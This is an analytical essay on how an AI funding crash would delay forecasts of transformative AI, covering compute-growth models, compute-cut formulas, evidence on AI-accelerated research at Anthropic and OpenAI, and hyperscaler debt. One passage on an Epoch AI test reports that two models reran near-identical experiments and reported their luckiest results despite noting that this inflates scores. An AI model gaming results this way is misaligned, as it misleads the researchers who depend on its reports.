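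Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows at a steady percentage rate until it approaches a ceiling, which is a share of world output. Growth then slows until spending rises only as fast as the world economy. The 80% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or from about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. The model runs many times, with new random values for the growth rate, the ceiling and the other inputs each time.

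The published median is 2029, based on spending growth of 146% to 246% a year. Epoch AI adopted that range in October 2023 after deciding that its previous range, 34% to 91%, relied too much on the largest training runs. The older version had a median of 2036. Epoch AI also raised its estimate of algorithmic progress in the same update, so the seven-year difference can't be attributed to spending alone.

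Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the tournament exercise on the older version. Using the superforecasters' inputs, which included spending growth of 6.4% to 11% a year, moved the median from 2036 to 2065. Using the experts' inputs moved it to 2052. Spending growth was again the largest cause of the shift, closely followed by algorithmic progress, which the forecasters this time expected to be slower than the model's default.

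Replacing the model's starting cost of about $60 million with the superforecasters' $35 million barely changed the date, so here too a one-off cut matters much less than slower growth.

### A threshold calculation

The same kind of calculation can be done by hand with round numbers. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the largest training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 10^18 operations, so the run uses 10^27 operations. Suppose also that transformative AI would need 10^32 operations with the algorithms available then, or 100,000 times as many.

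Let spending triple each year, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's current range. Let a dollar buy 30% more computing each year, and let algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of

3 × 1.3 × 2.5 = 9.75

a year. At almost tenfold a year, a 100,000-fold increase takes about five years, so the crossing date is early 2032.

If spending freezes at $1 billion, effective compute grows only 3.25-fold a year (1.3 × 2.5). The same increase then takes 9.8 years, and the crossing date moves to late 2036. Other spending paths give the following dates:

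| Spending on the largest training run | Crossing date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | Early 2032 | None |
| Falls to a third at once, then triples every year | Mid-2032 | 6 months |
| Stays flat for two years, then triples every year | Early 2033 | 1 year |
| Stays flat permanently | Late 2036 | 4.7 years |
| Falls to a third at once and stays there | Late 2037 | 5.6 years |

How soon growth resumes matters far more than how deep the cut is.

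The delay also depends on how long spending would have kept growing without a crash. Reaching the threshold in early 2032 would require a single training run costing about $260 billion. If the most anyone would ever pay is $16 billion, the low end of Epoch AI's range, spending reaches its limit in about two and a half years, and the threshold is reached in mid-2034 even without a crash. A permanent spending freeze in 2027 then adds 2.4 years instead of 4.7. So a forecaster who already expected spending to level off soon should change their timeline less after a crash.

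Algorithms make an even bigger difference. The table assumes that they keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to the budget. If they improve tenfold a year, Epoch AI's more recent best guess, the crossing date without a crash is early 2030 and a permanent freeze delays it by only 16 months. But a frozen budget would slow compute growth from almost fourfold a year to 30% a year, so compute would double about a fifth as often. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same factor, as under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, the crossing date would move from 2032 to about 2053. The rule is too pessimistic for a complete freeze, but the gap between 16 months and 21 years is much larger than the differences between most of the crashes in the table.

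### Davidson's model: spending with feedback

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, mainly estimated how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. This required simulating the growth of effective compute, so his model also gives a date for full automation. The median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors model gave with the same distribution of compute requirements.

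In this model, investment grows at roughly its existing rate until AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. In Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending on the largest training run then grows about 2.6-fold a year while the developer takes over a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share stops rising, growth drops to about 25% a year, which is Davidson's guess at how fast chip production could expand. He based the guess on the chip industry's recent revenue growth, the time it takes to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. The model caps spending at about 1% of world GDP.

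The hand calculation left out the effect of spending on the other two factors. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has produced about five doublings of operations per dollar for hardware and about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency for software. A broad loss of funding would therefore slow progress in chips and algorithms as well as the growth of training budgets. His simulations partly reflect this, because runs with slow investment growth in one area of AI usually have slow investment growth in the others too.

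The effect on hardware would take years to build up, because progress depends on cumulative research spending and one year's budget is a small part of that total. In Davidson's example, growth in the annual hardware research budget jumps from 5% to 17%, but growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10%. A cut would presumably take a similarly long time to have its full effect.

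In this model, AI can also help to fund its own development, because automating work makes GDP grow faster, and spending on compute grows faster with it. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, growth in spending on the largest training run rises by four percentage points. In a simplified version of the calculation, once AI has automated about 45% of cognitive tasks, it adds more to the growth of compute spending than rising human investment does. For hardware and software research, the threshold is about 25%. Compute spending is therefore the last of the three inputs to become largely independent of investors' decisions, so a crash could still hold back training budgets after AI had become the main source of growth in hardware and software research.

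Davidson's summary doesn't give a date for a spending freeze. The nearest figure is in his comparison with Cotra's biological anchors, where his faster spending growth brings the date forward by about two years and AI's contribution to research and the economy brings it forward by about six. Removing the extra spending growth would therefore delay the date by roughly two years, but it would leave Cotra's spending path, which is still a boom. Investment growth isn't among the seven inputs that Davidson ranks as mattering most to the speed of the transition from 20% to 100% automation, but it could still affect the date.

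The 2043 median is now out of date. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data.

### GATE and the AI Futures Model

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, treats investment as a choice that depends on expected returns, whereas Cotra and Davidson set growth rates for spending. To represent a crash in GATE, a user therefore has to change the reasons for investing, for example by making AI less productive or capital more expensive. Like Davidson's model, GATE takes its compute requirement from biological anchors and lets AI automate research gradually. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters, but gives no date for GATE with lower investment.

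The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence. Its researchers think benchmarks now provide better evidence than the brain about how much compute advanced AI needs, so they extrapolate METR's time horizon. The model's first stage ends with an automated coder. The second covers research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and ends when AI matches the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself, and in some simulations it reaches superintelligence within months.

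This model has no separate equation for funding. It takes as inputs projections of the leading project's compute and human workforce. Both projections assume that growth will slow, for reasons that include limits on investment, chip production, energy and recruitment. A user can represent a crash by entering a lower compute path, and other researchers have since simulated a tenfold compute cut using a modified version of the model.

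The December 2025 release partly shows how much these inputs matter. It moved the team's forecast for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of the five years. Another year came from including the compute needed for experiments, which the previous model had left out. The largest part, about two years, came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. There is no separate figure for compute growth, and the new projection has growth slowing moderately, without a crash.

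Uncertainty about the shape of the time-horizon trend can affect the forecast more than a modest compute slowdown. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, the automated coder arrives in 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and in 2034 if the trend is a plain exponential. With the faster doubling time of recent years, even the exponential version gives 2030. The authors have changed their dates several times since then, but the comparison still shows how much the forecast can depend on the trend.

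Most of the progress in the model's simulations comes from better software, but funding still matters because software research needs compute for experiments. This compute becomes the main constraint once AI has automated coding. Progress after that point still depends on compute growth, because in the median simulation improvements in research taste alone would not keep it accelerating. Each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before.

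### Where the crash has to come from

All these models except GATE take investment as an input, so they can estimate the delay from a given fall in spending, but not how likely the fall is or how quickly spending would recover. In the Direct Approach, each simulation draws one growth rate for spending and keeps it until the ceiling on spending starts to limit it. The published specification still contains the older growth rates, with a mean of 62.7% a year and a standard deviation of 22.3 points. With those values, spending shrinks in only about one simulation in 400, and then it shrinks every year. No simulation contains an ordinary bust, in which spending falls for two years and then recovers, so the model's wide range of dates doesn't account for the risk of one.

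Davidson's model has a similar gap. Investors recognize AI's potential once, and the model has no rule for what happens if they lose confidence. He acknowledges that it leaves out the incentives to invest and calls the assumptions he uses instead "hacky". GATE does connect investment to its returns, but the user would still have to add a crash caused by panic or rising interest rates.

The forecaster therefore has to supply both the probability of a crash and the path of the recovery, and the recovery can matter more. In the hand calculation, a 30% chance of a two-year freeze adds between three and four months to the expected date, while a 30% chance of a permanent freeze adds 17 months. Two people who agree on the probability of a crash can still differ by more than a year because they disagree about the recovery.

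Lowering the spending input accounts for only the causal effect of a crash. If new models had disappointed, a forecaster should probably also raise the compute requirement. A tenfold increase in the requirement moves the crossing date from early 2032 to early 2033 if spending keeps tripling. If spending is permanently frozen, it moves the date from late 2036 to late 2038, because each further tenfold increase takes nearly twice as long when only chips and algorithms are improving.

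The AI Futures forecasters consider evidence from AI revenue outside their model. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would shorten his timeline if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue doubled or grew less. He would make either change even if the model's projected compute stayed the same.

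## Simulated compute cuts and AI systems that do research

An analysis on the forum LessWrong uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model to simulate a 90% cut in an AI company's research compute, a loss no leading AI company has yet gone through. Progress became about 6 times slower in the median simulation, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8, and about 5 times slower if the cut came two years before the automated coder arrived.

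These figures compare a compute cut with a freeze. In both cases the company's compute and labour stop growing when it reaches some milestone, but in the cut its research compute also drops tenfold at that point. A step that would take two years under the freeze takes about twelve after the cut. If inputs kept growing, as in a boom, the same step would take less than two years, so the slowdown relative to a boom is more than sixfold.

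Research compute here includes experiments, AI agents that do research, and final training runs. The company cuts all three in the same proportion. A correction is very unlikely to remove 90% of the industry's chips, because chips keep working after their owners' share prices fall. But a single company that rents its chips could lose 90% of them if its funding ran out. The analysis also gives a formula that works for smaller cuts.

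### Training compute as a flow

Davidson's model, GATE and the original AI Futures Model all calculate effective compute by multiplying the compute a company has used for training so far by the current efficiency of its software. This method causes problems when compute falls suddenly. A company that loses nine tenths of its chips trains at a tenth of its former rate, but it keeps the models it has already trained.

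A modeller could represent a compute cut by dividing past training compute by ten. This overstates the slowdown, because the company's best model becomes much less capable overnight in the simulation, whereas a real company would still have that model and could keep improving it. The modeller could instead keep the past total and have it grow more slowly from then on. The total then barely changes while software keeps improving, and progress slows by about half or less. This understates the slowdown, because it applies every new algorithm to compute that the company used before the algorithm existed.

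The modified model instead multiplies each year's training compute by that year's software efficiency, and adds the result to what the company has already accumulated:

dE/dt = T × S

E is effective compute, T is training compute per year and S is software efficiency. Suppose a company has accumulated 100 units of effective compute and is adding 10 a year when its software becomes twice as efficient. In the older models, its effective compute doubles to 200. In the modified model, the existing 100 units don't change, but the company now adds 20 a year. If a crash also cuts its training compute tenfold, it adds only 2 a year.

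The simulations treat AI development as one continuous training run. In practice, companies sometimes start a new model from scratch, which takes far longer on a small budget. A real tenfold cut would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than they show.

### The slowdown formula

Software improves according to nearly the same law as in Whitfill and colleagues' growth model:

growth rate of S ∝ (research compute)^a ÷ S^b

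Here a is the elasticity of research effort to compute, and b measures how fast new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose a crash divides research compute by X. The rate of progress is the growth rate of E, which equals T × S ÷ E. T falls by a factor of X, so progress immediately slows by the same factor. Software (S) is then improving faster than E is growing, so each year's training adds proportionally more to what the company has accumulated, and progress partly recovers. It settles where E and S grow at the same rate, and N is the slowdown at that point.

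Now compare this company with one that only froze its compute, at the moment when each has the same E. The first has X times less training compute but progresses only N times more slowly, so its software must be X/N times as efficient. With a tenfold cut and a sixfold slowdown, that is 1.7 times. It needed better methods to reach the same capability, and it has already used up more of the easy ideas. Its software therefore improves more slowly both because it runs fewer experiments and because the remaining ideas are harder:

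N = X^a × (X/N)^b

Solving for N gives:

N = X^((a+b)/(1+b))

With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = 1, a tenfold cut slows progress 5.6-fold and a halving slows it 1.7-fold. If ideas barely got harder to find, b would be close to zero and a tenfold cut would slow progress only 3.2-fold. If they got harder very quickly, the slowdown would approach tenfold.

The simulated median of 6 corresponds to an exponent of 0.78. With that exponent, halving research compute slows progress 1.7-fold, and the ends of the 80% interval give slowdowns of 1.5-fold and 1.9-fold. Progress that would take two years with frozen inputs would therefore take roughly three to four years after a halving.

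The spread in the simulations comes mostly from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The next most important number is a, which comes from a poll of AI researchers, so it is informed opinion rather than a measurement. The formula also assumes that a stays the same over a tenfold range of compute, which may not be true today.

The same two equations can show how much a freeze alone slows progress. If research compute had been quadrupling every year, then with a = 0.5 and b = 1, software efficiency would have doubled and effective compute would have grown eightfold each year.

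| Research compute from now on | Time to 10 times the effective compute | Time to 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruples every year | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Frozen | 2.4 years | 10.4 years |
| Halved, then frozen | 4.2 years | 17.8 years |
| Cut tenfold, then frozen | 15.8 years | 61.5 years |

Freezing compute makes the hundredfold gain take almost five times as long, and halving compute as well multiplies the time by another 1.7. Losing the growth in compute again delays the gain more than a moderate cut does. But the calculation leaves out AI systems that do research, and their growing contribution could greatly shorten the longest times in the table.

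### How far labour can replace chips

AI systems might make up for missing chips by choosing experiments better, finding bugs before a run starts or learning more from each result. Economists measure how easily one input can take the place of another with the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and colleagues combine staff and experiments in a way that makes replacement fairly easy:

research effort = labour^w × compute^(1−w)

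The weight on labour, w, is 0.67 in the estimate they used for OpenAI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) adopts a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which w is 0.55. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives labour and compute about equal weight. With these weights, a company that lost half its compute for experiments would need 1.4, 1.8 or 2 times as much labour, respectively, to keep its research effort unchanged. After a tenfold cut, it would need 3.1, 6.6 or 10 times as much.

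If each input is of little use without the other, replacement quickly becomes impossible. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula becomes:

research effort = 1 ÷ (0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

Let labour and compute both start at 1. If compute halves, even unlimited labour only brings research effort back to its original level. If compute falls tenfold, unlimited labour brings research effort to only a fifth of that level.

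There is little evidence for choosing between these formulas. Under the first, an efficient company would divide its research budget between labour and compute in proportion to their weights, so actual spending offers a clue. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, Epoch AI's estimates show companies spending less on research staff than on research compute. That suggests labour's weight is below one half, so compute may be harder to replace than any of the three weights implies.

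Some work does turn labour directly into saved compute. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A faster script trains the same model in less chip time, which would help a company short of chips. But speeding up a known procedure is easier than discovering a better one, which may also require large experiments.

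It is also unclear how much past progress came from discoveries. Epoch AI suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might come from better training data. Data also depends on funding, because companies pay people to write it or use compute to generate it.

A company with few chips can also copy its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways such a company could compete: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, replicating their inventions, or training on data their models produce. Only the first could put it ahead. Copying would therefore reduce the effect of a crash that hurt one company, but would help little if a crash hit all the leaders together, because there would be less new work to copy.

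Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on the same scarce chips as the experiments. In a crash, a company could run more AI researchers only by running fewer experiments, unless better software let each chip do more.

### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) gave the most detailed outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. A METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer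 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

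METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The public evidence for that share is weak because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, notes that the redactions included the reasons for crediting AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. That analysis would have been especially useful for judging the effect of a crash.

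If AI did double Anthropic's progress, Cotra calculates that it must have sped up the researchers far more. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and training compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times. Labour is only one of two inputs to better algorithms, so if the two have equal weight, labour's speed-up has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

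A separate estimate by METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated that, if the code is of equal quality, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The gap between twofold and tenfold shows that the data only loosely constrain AI's contribution.

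None of these estimates shows what happened to compute for experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that research compute as a whole may still have grown faster. A company whose researchers became ten times as productive would have ten times as many ideas to test and a strong incentive to buy or reassign chips to test them. One Anthropic researcher quoted in Barlark's summary reported being limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

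Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic scaled research compute in step with AI's boost to labour. With Greenblatt's weights, labour then accounts for 55% of the extra research effort and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with 20% unexplained. The split depends on each extra chip costing about the same. If the cost rose steeply, Anthropic would have added fewer chips and AI's share would be larger. For AI's share to return to 80%, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

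The difference between these two accounts is large in a crash. Suppose AI makes labour ten times as productive. If research compute also grows tenfold, research effort grows tenfold. If the company can't afford more chips, the same boost to labour raises research effort only 3.5-fold (10^0.55). Research would still be faster than before AI helped, but the company would lose most of the gain.

The disagreement is sharper when the formula uses an elasticity of 0.5, because unlimited labour can then at most double research effort while compute stays fixed. Cotra's calculation requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. METR's finding would therefore be evidence against strong bottlenecks if research compute grew no faster than usual, but little evidence either way if it grew much faster. How fast it grew is unresolved, because Tadepalli infers the faster growth from Anthropic's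 incentives and does not have the company's figures.

In another explanation, AI labour plays a much smaller part. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, responded to METR's assessment by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, so perhaps it was getting the same gain a year late. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, on three of its four measures.

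METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of it. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speed-up is little evidence that AI labour could keep research going through a funding crash.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmark scores combine the effects of several stages of training. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published data on pretraining alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and give each model's log-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly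 seven times as fast.

Such a jump is striking because scaling laws normally predict smaller gains as loss falls. A company could produce it with better methods, more compute or both. OpenAI's record doesn't separate their effects, so it can't show whether progress would have continued on a smaller budget.

A reader of the METR post proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on AI systems doing research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its scientists kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. When it solved its pretraining problems around March 2026, it could apply two years of ideas at once and then train several larger models in quick succession. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

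In this scenario, a temporary crash would be less harmful than in a simple model, because researchers who lacked chips could still collect ideas that work at small scale, and the first large training runs after the recovery could combine them. In a long crash, the ideas would sit unused. The scenario also requires companies to keep their researchers, which those short of money may not do.

In any case, loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although its models became much more capable. The progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into units between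 GPT-4 and GPT-4o and its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the jump.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a comparable curve for Anthropic in December and stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Broad capability indices, however, show no matching break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively explains this gap by suggesting that models may differ in how much they gain from writing out many tokens before they answer. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress towards transformative AI, and forecasters should not shorten a timeline, or protect it from delay, by anything like that factor.

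### A test of AI as an inventor

Speeding up human researchers is different from replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method by themselves. The test used a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the paper on this method. Each was given 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to beat a strong existing method.

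On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and correcting for that and for gains that came only from repeated runs lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the luckiest results, although they wrote in their own notes that this would inflate the scores.

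This matters for a company with few chips, because each repeated run uses compute that could have tested a new idea, and a misleading report may lead human researchers to pursue a useless method. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time and produced almost nothing that would help another company train with less compute. On this evidence, autonomous AI researchers would not have made up for cancelled experiments in a crash in autumn 2026.

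The models also had difficulty turning a known idea into a working result. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper, still scored below the original method, and so did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the text. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. The test also excludes the way Anthropic's staff work, with people choosing the direction and AI doing much of the labour. Epoch AI's test and METR's assessment are compatible because AI can make human researchers much faster before it can do research without them.

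### A crash before and after research is automated

If compute remains the bottleneck, a crash delays progress for as long as compute grows more slowly. Better AI does not remove the delay, because AI systems that do research soon run out of compute for experiments. In that case, the proportional rule is roughly right for a slowdown in compute growth, and the tenfold-cut formula is roughly right for a sudden loss of compute. The slowdown would also delay every later milestone, so a crash just before the automated coder arrives could still delay superintelligence by years.

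Software-only acceleration happens only if better software adds AI research labour fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues' equation with labour, combined with the values they use for OpenAI, gives a rough threshold at which each doubling of software efficiency would have to nearly triple the effective amount of AI research labour. A doubling lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers, so each one would also have to become about 50% more productive. If the increase in labour is larger than this, progress on fixed hardware speeds up without new investment, and if it is smaller, progress slows down over time.

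No one has measured that number. In a scenario from the economist Li Gan, AI labour is strong enough for progress to accelerate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period from the automated coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed it lasts 18 months. Research compute doubles every six months, quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, and the AI at the end does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start with the same compute. Gan took the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements and did not estimate them from data. Changing only the path of compute in his equation gives these durations:

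| Research compute from the automated coder on | Time to AI that beats top experts |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every 22 months | 26 months |
| Frozen | 32 months |
| Halved, then frozen | 45 months |
| Cut tenfold, then frozen | 100 months |

If spending stayed flat, the world's stock of chips would be doubling about every 22 months in the third year. In this scenario, then, flat spending adds eight months and a complete freeze adds fourteen. A tenfold cut still adds almost seven years, so a collapse in compute can delay even research that accelerates on its own.

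The timing of the freeze matters even more. If it comes twelve months into the same 18-month period, the last part takes just over seven months instead of six, because AI research is by then so productive that a little more compute growth makes hardly any difference. A LessWrong commenter found a similar pattern when simulating attacks on data centres and the AI supply chain. Removing 90% of the leading company's present and future compute delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years if done early, but by about six months if done shortly before the final system finished training.

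A crash in late 2026 would come before the period that Gan models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers still supply much of the judgement, and they need compute to test it. Even a forecaster who expects software-only acceleration should therefore allow for a crash delaying its start. Only a crash after that start could leave the rest of the timeline almost unchanged.

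## How quickly a market fall reaches the supply of compute

The simulations start from an assumed loss of chips. How quickly a fall in share prices would reduce the supply depends mostly on who is paying for the chips and how many they have already committed to buy.

### What the largest buyers can afford

Quiroz-Gutierrez broke down the $828 billion planned for 2026 by company, using earnings releases and calls:

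| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

The first four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Their plans for 2026 are therefore up to 80% higher.

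Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings or raise money from outside. Microsoft's operations still cover its capex. They brought in almost $183 billion in its latest fiscal year, and its planned capex for 2026 would use more than 90% of that.

Alphabet has gone further, spending $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026 and reporting negative free cash flow of $9 billion, according to Subhani (2026) in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*. Its operations must therefore have brought in about $42 billion in cash, or 82% of the capex.

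If Alphabet had been unable to raise any money that quarter and had not touched its savings, it would have had to cut capex by 18%, a fairly mild cut for a complete loss of outside funding. The larger effect would come later, because its capex could then grow only as fast as its operating cash flow. Alphabet's revenue was growing 25% a year, far more slowly than the industry's capex.

If every buyer of AI chips were in Alphabet's position and its operating cash grew 25% a year, capex would stay roughly level in the first year (0.82 × 1.25 = 1.03) and then grow 25% a year. Under the assumptions in the earlier table on flat spending, a stock of 100 units of compute would reach about 490 after three years, compared with 1,079 if the boom continued and 384 if spending stayed flat. By then the stock would be doubling about every 16 months, instead of every 10 to 11.

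This is probably too optimistic for a real crash, because operating cash also depends on the boom. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year, and its customers include Anthropic, which pays partly with investors' money. But even without outside funding, the hyperscalers could keep adding a lot of compute.

### Debt and promises to pay

Borrowing has filled much of the gap. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to US Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

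Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told members of the European Parliament in November that large bond sales had already raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. She added that euro-area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly.

Shareholders and lenders do not always become pessimistic together. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported that share prices had risen far more than debt prices. Lenders had never been as optimistic as shareholders, so a fall in AI shares need not stop AI companies from selling bonds.

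Ordinary debt is also the smaller part of what the companies owe. The Fed governor Michael Barr expected the balance-sheet debt of seven large technology companies to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion in leases that the seven had signed but that had not yet started. It counted another $2 trillion or more in take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered, and in guarantees of what an asset will be worth later. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB, using a different method and a sample that included Anthropic, arrived at more than $4 trillion.

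BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes how a hyperscaler can get a data centre without borrowing the money itself. A separate company, often a joint venture, buys or builds the site. Its sponsors put in some equity, and it borrows the rest from private lenders. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or a promise to buy the capacity, and it may add guarantees. The lenders rely on the hyperscaler's payments to get their money back.

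Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana works this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture, so the full debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds carried an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%.

Under US accounting rules, a lease appears on the balance sheet only when the asset comes into use, so Meta and its peers will show more debt as their new data centres open. In the ECB's downside case, earnings disappoint during the same period, which would worsen the companies' leverage and credit ratings. Borrowing for the next round of data centres would then become harder just as the chips from the last round came into use, so the compute available for AI research could increase at first.

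The headline totals overstate the danger to the companies. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the Fed's figure from the seven companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4%. Most of the rest was the companies' own leases and orders. The total is also an undiscounted maximum, so it counts payments due many years from now at full value. Cape Fear Advisors is a small advisory firm writing on its own blog, but the Fed also warns that the total isn't directly comparable with debt.

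The supply of compute depends more on how binding companies' commitments are than on their total size. A company that has signed a lease or placed a take-or-pay order must pay even if its shares collapse, so it saves little by refusing the chips. Such commitments make the compute more likely to arrive, though they also make the company more fragile in a crash. They can still be renegotiated, because a supplier may prefer a smaller order to a bankrupt customer.

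The speed also depends on who the lenders are. Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB forum, argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds provide much of the money in this boom, and that they are steadier than banks because nobody can withdraw their funding overnight. He compares a data centre's 20-year life with a pension fund's 20-year obligations. The comparison suits the building better than the chips, which lose most of their value within a few years.

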